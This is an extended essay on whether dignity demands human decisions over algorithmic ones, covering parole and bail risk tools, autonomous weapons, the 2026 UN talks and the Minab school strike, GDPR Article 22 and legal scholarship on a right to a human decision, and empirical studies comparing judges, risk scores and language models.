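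Suppose that 100 prisoners have the same profile and that 30 of them would reoffend if released. If a parole board keeps all 100 in prison because a machine puts each man's risk at 30 percent, it also holds the 70 who would not have reoffended. It would hold the same 70 if it decided without the machine that "men like this are a bad risk". That judgement is also a generalisation, though without a number, so it doesn't treat the prisoners any more as individuals.

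Some narrower complaints remain. One is that a decision may rest on evidence unrelated to the person's own conduct, such as where they grew up. A legislature can forbid both machines and humans to use such evidence, though their decisions would then be somewhat less accurate. Another is that a score based on a dozen facts ignores most of what distinguishes one defendant from another. But a system given the whole file and a transcript of the interview may take account of more details about a person than a judge does in four minutes, so this complaint is not a reason to prefer humans in general.

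Susienka's main example of bad statistical judgement is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. She reports that it more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. The company that owns it rejects many of the criticisms. A man who spends longer in prison because his data resemble those of other Black defendants has a serious grievance, but the grievance is about bias, and he would have the same one against a human judge who reasoned that way.

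Humans can also refuse to consider people as individuals. North Carolina's legislators made the death penalty mandatory for first-degree murder, and juries applied it. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down the law, partly because it left no room to consider the particular offender.

The complaint is strongest when the state punishes someone, because a sentence is supposed to respond to what the offender did, not to what similar people went on to do. It is weaker when a court decides on bail, because the court has to predict what the defendant will do next, and neither a human nor a machine can do that without comparing him with other people.

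### Being killed by a machine

Susienka says less about weapons, because soldiers often have no time to take back control and because the duties she describes come from relationships of care. But others have developed the dignity argument most fully for weapons. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. He said that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have powers of life and death over humans (quoted in JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). He presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, when states first discussed such weapons in an international forum. He warned them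 of "mechanical slaughter", according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

Much of Heyns's report concerns civilians, whom a machine might fail to tell apart from fighters. But he also asked whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill anybody, including an enemy soldier. If it is, he reasoned, no degree of technical skill could justify it. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued along similar lines in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He held that a killing is arbitrary, and so unlawful, unless a human has considered whether it is justified. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

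1. Killing someone respects their dignity only if the killer has considered whether this death is justified.
2. Nobody can consider that without understanding what a human life is worth.
3. A machine has no such understanding.
4. So a weapon that chooses its own targets violates the dignity of whoever it kills, even if the laws of war allow the killing.

Campaigners quickly took up the argument. *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, repeats the third premise, that inanimate machines cannot understand or respect the value of life. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* argues that autonomous weapons threaten dignity as well as the right to life and the right to a remedy.

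The first premise is hard to reconcile with ordinary warfare. A gunner who shells a position several miles away doesn't know who is there, and a soldier who buries a landmine never sees the person who steps on it. If both violate dignity, the argument rules out much of what armies do and gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons. One could reply that the gunner's commander has considered, though only in general terms, whether the deaths are justified, but a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can do that too.

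Dieter Birnbacher makes a related criticism in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016). He warns against stretching dignity to cover everything objectionable about a weapon, and he doubts that it matters to victims whether the aircraft bombing them has a pilot. Amanda Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons, but in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) she advises against relying on dignity alone, because the word has several meanings and humans with older weapons also kill people in degrading ways. She thinks the stronger objections are that it is hard to make machines obey the laws of war and that they might make wars more likely.

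An example extends Birnbacher's point about victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army attacks 100 military posts in and around a town, and that ten civilians die by mistake if humans choose the targets but four if the weapons do. A resident who doesn't know whether she will be among the dead has good reason to want the weapons to choose. If humans chose instead, it would be strange to tell the families of the six additional dead that this had protected their relatives' dignity. A real weapon might do worse than humans, or do well in tests and badly in a city.

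Defenders of the dignity argument could appeal to the German judgment on hijacked planes, which did not let the state balance some lives against others. But the army in this example kills innocent people under either policy, so a strict ban on killing them would require the army to call off the attack. The ban would give the army no reason to prefer the policy that kills ten.

The example doesn't apply to an enemy soldier, whom the laws of war allow the army to kill. But a human attacker can show him mercy. Soldiers have sometimes held their fire when they found an enemy asleep or half dressed, though no rule obliged them to. The same freedom allows cruelty, and Heyns himself acknowledged that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or hatred. Designers could also build a weapon that accepts surrender, but it would be harder to build one that spares people for reasons no one could write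 down in advance. This may be the best argument that a soldier loses something when a machine decides to kill him.

### What states have agreed

States have made little progress towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia were among those opposed. Delegates instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

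Governments at the conference argued mainly about law. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. A majority thought those laws were written without automated targeting in mind. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which includes states that are only open to negotiating one.

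The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put hostilities beyond the limits of human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). Neither phrase specifies what degree of control humans must keep. A commander who limits where and for how long a weapon may search for tanks has some control over it even if nobody approves each target, but Asaro's argument requires more control than that.

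Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said about their agreement the next day. Bessent, who calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, first said the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because it would allow drones to pick every target themselves once a general had ordered the offensive. Even the first version requires only that a human be involved, which could mean reading a summary.

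The presidents do not seem to have gone further than this. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Xi's visit to Washington in September had already produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026).

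### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many people may have worked on them at once.

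AI's role in the strike on the school is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

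If Amodei is right about the final decision, the attackers had case-by-case control, and a human chose to hit the building. That would satisfy a rule that a human must make every decision to kill, but not Asaro, who wants the human to have considered whether the killing was justified. Nobody could do that properly from records that failed to show a school. Susienka also wants somebody to take responsibility for the decision. Almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not publicly explained who made it or on what information.

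## A right to a human decision or a right to a better one

Rules about human control of weapons bind commanders but give the people in the target area no claim of their own. Some civilian laws do give the affected person a claim, so a woman whose bank's software refuses her a loan may be able to insist that a human look at her application. If everyone has such a right whenever the stakes are high, dignity requires human supremacy at least for those who ask for it, even when the human is the worse judge. The main rival proposal is that people have a right to a good decision but not to choose who or what makes it.

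### What the right consists of

Only the person a decision is about holds the right, and they hold it against the public body or company that uses the machine. If a prisoner can ask for a human parole board, the people he might rob after his release still can't ask for the machine, even though they have a stake in the outcome.

It is harder to say when a human must be involved. People choose every system's goal and data, so almost any system would satisfy a right to human involvement at some stage. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq therefore treats the right as a demand for human judgement after the system has assessed a particular person.

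*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes three main versions of the right. In one, a person can contest the machine's decision before a human reviewer who has final authority. In another, she can opt out and have a human decide instead. The strictest version excludes machines from certain kinds of decision, which is odd for a right because she can't choose the machine even if she prefers it.

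According to the same paper, political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right. It names the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. These endorsements are often only ethics guidelines. The American one was a 2022 White House blueprint, which the human rights lawyer Yuval Shany calls "now-abandoned" in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). Treaties are firmer commitments, and Shany reported in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) that an African Union convention containing the right came into force in June 2023. At the end of that year, a Council of Europe convention had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed.

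The versions also differ on whether people can waive the right. A prisoner who accepts a machine's answer and doesn't appeal has declined to use his right once, while a benefits claimant who signs away all future appeals has given up the right itself before she knows what she will need it for. Someone can consistently allow the prisoner's choice and forbid the claimant's.

### The right in European law

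Europe has had some form of a right to a human decision since 1978, when France barred courts from judging people's conduct on the basis of automated personality profiles. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It allows decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

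The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves room for evasion, because a human has arguably made the decision if a clerk glances at a score before refusing a loan. The EU's Court of Justice reduced that room in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A borrower can therefore have a claim against a company she never dealt with. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody invokes it, whereas Huq and others had described it as an opt-out.

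*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what people may find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used their personal data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh its interests against the customer's. The court said people need this information to contest a decision, since someone who doesn't know why a machine refused them has little to put to a human reviewer.

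Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, but it does not give the person being judged a right to have the overseer look at their case. A welfare office could comply without anyone ever opening a particular claimant's file.

Companies have pressed for lighter rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission's text would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could also treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The governments of the member states agreed their position on the data rules on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). White noted the next day in *EU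 member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so final negotiations had not begun and Article 22 was unchanged. The Commission had also proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14.

The GDPR doesn't cover criminal justice, so a prisoner could not use Article 22 to challenge an automated parole decision. A companion directive for police and prisons forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention.

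### Huq's case against the right

Huq writes about decisions by the state and begins with a story that favours the right to a human decision. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq then examines the possible justifications for the right and finds that none supports it in general.

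One argument for a right to a human decision is that humans decide more accurately. Huq replies that machines usually make fewer mistakes on tasks that both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which letting a machine decide whom to release could have cut the share of repeat offenders from 20 percent to 10. The law also doesn't promise anyone a correct result. Courts that convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt accept that they will convict some innocent people. Huq takes machine bias seriously, but he thinks that sending the cases back to humans may reproduce the same bias with more errors overall.

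People may also want to take part in a decision even if it changes nothing. Huq doubts that the law protects this interest for its own sake, since most defendants take part through a lawyer. Appearing before a hurried official who ranks you, and may dislike you, can be more humiliating than dealing with an impersonal program. He suggests that the wish for a human audience may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that the next generation won't share. But in a footnote he concedes that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if it treats them as responsible equals who take part. A proceduralist would make this claim, and existing courts' failure to live up to it doesn't refute it.

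Huq briefly argues that the hope of mercy can't support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That doesn't follow. A person may have no right to mercy and still have a right to be judged by someone capable of it, just as a job applicant has no right to the job but may have a right to an interviewer who is free to offer it.

The argument that best fits Taylor's case is that people know things about themselves that the machine does not, and need somebody to tell. Huq makes several replies:

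1. Reviewers overturn correct decisions too, as the invented parole board did. Huq cites studies in which probation officers' changes to risk scores made the scores less accurate.
2. The wrong people may appeal. For every Catherine Taylor there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor", whose claim the machine rightly refused and who tells the reviewer a good story. Huq expects money and education to predict who appeals better than merit does.
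3. Reversing a correct refusal has victims. A home that goes to Elizabeth is not available to a family that qualifies for it.
4. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, any other fact makes no difference, whoever hears it.
5. If the machine lacks a fact that does count, officials should add it for everybody instead of correcting one file at a time.

These replies are strong against a general right of review but weaker against a right to correct false records. A check of the records would have cleared Taylor, so nobody had to take her word for anything.

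Huq also considers the demand that the state give reasons. He observes that officials often give none. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns away appeals without explanation. A machine's designers, by contrast, build reasons into it when they choose its goal and its data. But those are reasons for having the system. They could justify checking every applicant's background without explaining why the check flagged Taylor. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the European court required an explanation of the particular case.

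Huq applies a distinction from recent work on evidence to the complaint that machines judge people as types. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now. A friend who sees the screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another colour. Guesses like the owner's are good enough for predictions but a poor basis for punishment, because people have less reason to obey the law if the state will punish them for belonging to a suspect group whatever they do. Huq concludes that machines may be unsuited to findings of guilt, but most of the uses he has in mind are predictions.

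The remaining justifications concern society as a whole. Human decisions slow the state down, leave the law room to change and may limit the power of whoever owns the machines. Huq accepts that these effects can matter, and even that keeping humans in charge of lethal drones might be obligatory if it restrained the use of drones without seriously harming the war effort. But he thinks audits and limits on concentrated power would serve such purposes better than a right that depends on individuals each choosing to use it.

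### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not depend on flawed data and must meet the usual standards of performance, and it must also respect due process, privacy and equality. The name can mislead because forecasters use "calibrated" more narrowly. They call predictions calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people rated at 30 percent reoffend. If 300 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend, a machine that rates them all at 30 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless to a parole board deciding whom to release. Huq's wider definition excludes that machine only if somebody sets a performance standard that it fails.

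He thinks machines should not decide where the data are poor, where nothing measurable captures what matters (he mentions the rating of teachers), or where the decision involves a moral judgement. But he bases these limits on what machines can do, and he says the last one holds "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". He would therefore leave fewer decisions to humans as machines improved, whereas someone who thinks that dignity requires a human decision will want humans to keep the same decisions however good machines become.

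The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese, endorses and extends Huq's argument. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He points to eBay, which automatically settles disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used the system are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Much less is at stake in these disputes than in a prison sentence, but some people wait years for a human to decide a benefits claim, and they might well prefer a machine too.

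Popular pressure can also lead to worse decisions. Huq recalls that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to residents' demands for human decisions and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found far fewer, so some residents presumably kept defective pipes.

The main weakness of a right to a better decision is that it is hard to enforce. Huq says the question for someone like Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. To answer that, she would need evidence about thousands of other applicants, whereas she would need only her own file to ask for a human decision. In Michigan, a fraud-detection system called MIDAS accused more than 40,000 people of wrongly claiming benefits, and 93 percent of the accusations turned out to be false. MIDAS clearly violated the right Huq proposes. But each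 person could have invoked a right to human review on the day the letter came, before anyone had the figures.

That is an advantage only if the reviewers examine the cases, and people who work alongside a machine often don't. Huq could add that a competent audit before launch would have spared all 37,000. A legislature could combine the two methods by guaranteeing a human decision until a system has passed an independent audit, and again whenever it fails one.

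### The defenders

The figures for MIDAS come from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that nobody should be able to trade the right away. He imagines a state that offers people on disability benefits an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media accounts for signs that they are fit for work and accept a machine-learning program's decision without appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce such a contract, even if somebody could show that the claimants would be better off with it. In his view, due process in all but trivial or routine cases includes a chance to explain one's case, a human judgement, an explanation of that judgement and an appeal.

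His objection to the bargain is persuasive, but it doesn't depend much on a machine making the decision. The contract would be nearly as bad if a human clerk read the claimant's posts, decided that she was fit for work and allowed no appeal. Its main faults are the snooping, the lack of any appeal and the use of $240 a year to tempt people who badly need the money.

To argue that the decision-maker should be human, Pasquale relies on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who hold that judgement in a democracy should be "role-reversible", meaning that the person who judges could have been the one judged and must live under the same rules. A judge who sends a man to prison could go to prison herself if she committed his crime, but a machine couldn't, so it can't take the decision as seriously. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility matters even if it doesn't make decisions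 more accurate.

Role-reversibility explains why a jury of fellow citizens seems fitting at a criminal trial, but it applies less well to other high-stakes decisions. A citizen who rules on an asylum claim is in no danger of deportation, and an official with a secure salary may never need the benefit she withdraws. If the argument holds, these people are nearly as unsuitable to decide as a machine, and perhaps asylum seekers should have refugees among their judges.

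The philosopher John Tasioulas makes a more guarded case in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He argues that debates about machine judges focus too much on outputs, such as whether a ruling conforms to the law, and neglect the process that leads to them. The qualities he values in that process are explainability, answerability and reciprocity between the court and the person before it. Machines may come to explain their rulings as well as judges do, but it is harder to see how a machine, or the minister who bought it, could answer for a ruling about a particular defendant. Tasioulas counts the loss of these qualities against machine judges but doesn't rule them out, which leaves open the possibility that large enough gains could outweigh the loss in some settings.

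Shany bases his case on how new human rights gain recognition. He says human rights differ from ordinary legal rights in that everyone has them, nobody can lose them and states must protect them, including against companies. New ones tend to be recognized once they have a moral justification, an analysis showing that they would do more good than harm, and broad political support. Shany finds that lawmakers have already justified the right to a human decision by appealing to dignity, equality and the danger of arbitrary power. Because laws in Europe, Africa, China and several American states contained some form of the right, he judged in 2023 that it was well on its way to becoming a human right.

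This is evidence that the right is spreading, but it doesn't answer Huq, who asks whether the lawmakers' reasons are good. Shany is open about this limit. In his lecture *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), he set out to examine existing justifications for the right, not to offer a new moral theory. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, he also accepts that "not every personal preference deserves to be recognized as a right", which is close to Huq's remark about aesthetic preferences.

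His 2025 paper comes closer to a moral argument. Shany suggests that being subject to a machine's decisions may itself raise questions of dignity, because a machine cannot feel empathy or regard someone as more than a collection of data. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) also appeals to dignity in arguing that humans should keep the final say, or at least a power of review, over decisions about credit, health care, jobs and criminal justice. This appeal to dignity is close to Susienka's argument from recognition and faces the same difficulty, since human officials can also process people without any empathy. Shany also notes that patients might claim the opposite right and insist on AI that performs better than human doctors, because international law already gives them a right to the highest attainable standard of health.

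### Before, after and above the loop

A person could reject Huq's trust in machines and still think the right to a human decision has been a mistake. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the purposes people have given for Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to stop protecting human decisions as such and instead foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop.

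In parole, involvement before the loop might mean prisoners' and victims' groups help decide whether to use a machine and how much risk to accept. After the loop, a prisoner could contest the result. Above it, a regulator or parliament could monitor the machine's record and stop its use. This arrangement would combine ultimate control with appeals and give a say to victims, whom the individual right leaves out. It would not satisfy someone who thinks each prisoner is owed a human judge. It could also fail for the same reason as Article 22, if the people involved had too little time or power to change anything.

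### Choosing the less accurate judge

In the invented parole example, a machine made 120 errors in 1,000 cases and a human board made 200. Suppose that 580 of the prisoners would stay out of trouble and 420 would not, and that the machine refuses parole to 400, 350 of them rightly and 50 wrongly. If the law excludes machines, the board decides every case and makes 200 errors. Under the other two versions of the right, the number of errors depends on what prisoners choose and when.

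Suppose a prisoner must choose between the machine and the board before either has looked at his case. If he would stay out of trouble, the machine has about a 9 percent chance of wrongly keeping him in prison, and the board about 21 percent. Choosing the board more than doubles this risk but hardly changes the danger to other people. Even if all 1,000 prisoners chose the board, there would be only ten more wrongful releases. People are allowed to refuse an operation that would save their lives, and it is hard to see why a prisoner should not be allowed to make this smaller sacrifice to be judged by a human.

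Once the machine has refused a prisoner, however, he has nothing to lose by appealing. All 400 refused prisoners therefore have reason to appeal, including the 350 who would reoffend. Suppose the board frees 30 of the 50 whom the machine wrongly refused, but also mistakenly frees 60 of the 350.

| Invented example, 1,000 cases | Wrongful releases | Wrongful refusals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
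| Machine alone | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Every prisoner chooses the board in advance | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Every refused prisoner appeals to the board | 130 | 20 | 150 |

Appeals produce fewer errors than letting everyone choose the board, but they shift harm onto others. They free 30 men who should go home and 60 who will commit another crime. The victims of those crimes never chose a human judge. Shany's account allows for this problem, since most human rights are not absolute and states may restrict them to protect other people.

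Harm to others isn't a decisive objection to appeals, because criminal law already accepts such harm. Every country that demands strong proof of guilt, in order to protect the innocent, lets some dangerous people go free who later harm others. A defender of appeals could say that the 30 men deserve similar protection. But, as with the board's veto, the public could have the machine adjusted instead, which might free as many men and lead to fewer crimes. The defender then has to argue that being heard by a human is worth the additional crimes.

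Under Huq's right, a prisoner could demand that the prison service use sound data, test the machine regularly and check that it doesn't treat one group unfairly, but he couldn't demand that the board decide his case. Humans would still decide how much risk justifies keeping someone locked up, because that is a moral question. The total would stay at 120 errors, but the 50 men whom the machine wrongly refused would have no further remedy, because the system used to assess them was sound.

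A narrower appeal would help some of those 50 without reopening all 400 cases. A prisoner could have a human check any fact he disputes, such as a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name, and the machine would then reassess him using the corrected file. This would not help a prisoner whose file is accurate but who thinks he has changed. Only a right to a fresh human judgement would help him, and the board would have to distinguish him from all the others who say they have changed.

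## What human review does to decisions in practice

Whether a parole board can tell which prisoners have really changed is a question of fact. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement mainly in American bail courts, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until trial. Their results bear on both the claim that machines decide some high-stakes matters better than people do and the claim that a human with the last word exercises judgement instead of passing on the machine's answer.

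### Why bail records are hard to read

Bail is easier to study than most legal decisions because researchers can tell whether a release was a mistake by checking whether the defendant came to court and avoided arrest. But, as with parole, nobody finds out what the people kept in jail would have done if released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Researchers can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have jailed them for something the records omit, such as a threat made in court.

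Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which helps with part of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 get into trouble. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 do. An algorithm then picks the 200 it rates as most dangerous from the lenient judge's 900. Because she released all of them, their outcomes are on record. If 100 of them got into trouble, jailing those 200 would have left 700 people free, the same number the strict judge released, but 80 of them would have gotten into trouble instead of 105. There is still no way to know from the records what the 100 defendants the lenient judge jailed would have done if released.

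*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) made this kind of comparison for bail decisions in New York City. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews its results along with later research. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut misconduct (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more misconduct. Judges often released high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions also outperformed the judges. That could happen if judges have sensible general policies but apply them inconsistently, since the model would copy the policies without the inconsistency. However, nobody used the algorithm to decide real cases, and the researchers had to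 test several assumptions about the defendants whom no judge would release.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was much less favourable to the algorithm. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation with 943 in which the judge did not. Seeing it raised the judges' agreement with it from about 70 to 75 percent of cases, but they made just as many mistakes. Following the PSA alone would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judges made, because it tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave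 worse results than the judges' own decisions.

Kleinberg's algorithm learned complicated patterns from a large number of local cases, while the PSA adds up points for nine facts and uses the same formula everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools in use are simple formulas like the PSA. Some algorithms predict misconduct better than judges do, but a court that buys a risk tool may not be getting one of them.

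### What happens when judges overrule the score

The New York study compared judges with an algorithm they never saw, whereas the 62 judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) saw an algorithm's score and could overrule it. They decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. They overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those in which the algorithm recommended detention. A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it would, which is a difference of values and not a mistake. The study therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

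On that comparison, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by tossing a coin to decide when to overrule it.

The other 10 percent, or about six judges, beat the algorithm. They used the information in the score much as their colleagues did but made better use of information the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

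These judges heard little from defendants. They usually decided from a written report before the defendant appeared by video link, and the appearance generally lasted less than five minutes. The results also depend on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. Without using the random assignment of cases, the researchers could only have placed the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0 and 98 percent.

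Human review pushes decisions in different directions in different places. The Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the PSA, but judges in Utah were far harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided on paper, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. They read the charges and an officer's paragraph or two about the arrest. In 52.7 percent of all cases decided without the PSA, judges imposed cash bail where it would have recommended release. When judges saw the PSA, the figure was 46.1 percent. Imai and colleagues show that whether this was an improvement depends on the values assigned to needless detention and to crime. The case for showing judges the score generally gets stronger as more weight is given to the harm of cash bail.

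Across the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges. Recommendations may matter more when a case is close. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. The prediction alone doesn't explain this increase. Perhaps the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can say they followed official advice if the defendant commits a crime.

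In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when the humans were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a human tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

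### How good a reviewer has to be

Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose a machine gets a fraction *e* of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer overrules a fraction *c* of the wrong decisions and a fraction *w* of the right ones. Per case, the reviewer removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *w*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The machine in the invented parole example errs in 12 percent of cases, so the board would have to be more than seven times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. In fact it overruled 25 percent of the wrong decisions and about 7 percent of the right ones, which is a ratio of less than four. It could tell good decisions from bad ones to some extent, and it still added errors. If the machine's error rate fell to 1 percent, the ratio would have to exceed 99. A reviewer who is useful today could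 thus become harmful without getting any worse, simply because the machine improved. (The formula counts all errors equally, so it can undervalue a reviewer who mostly prevents the graver kind.)

### Language models against judges and doctors

Judges have an advantage over risk scores, which use only a few facts, but a language model can read the same briefs and records as a judge and write an opinion. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied the precedent and a legally irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model's decisions followed the precedent regardless of sympathy, much as law students' decisions had. The judges gave the precedent less weight and favoured the sympathetic defendant.

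*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compares how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided a dispute about a woman badly hurt in a car accident. Nebraska law would give her $750,000 for her suffering, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, so the court must decide which law applies. Wyoming courts follow a strict rule that selects the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts use a looser standard that selects the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the one where both people lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Some older models, which did not reason step by step, did slightly worse than the judges.

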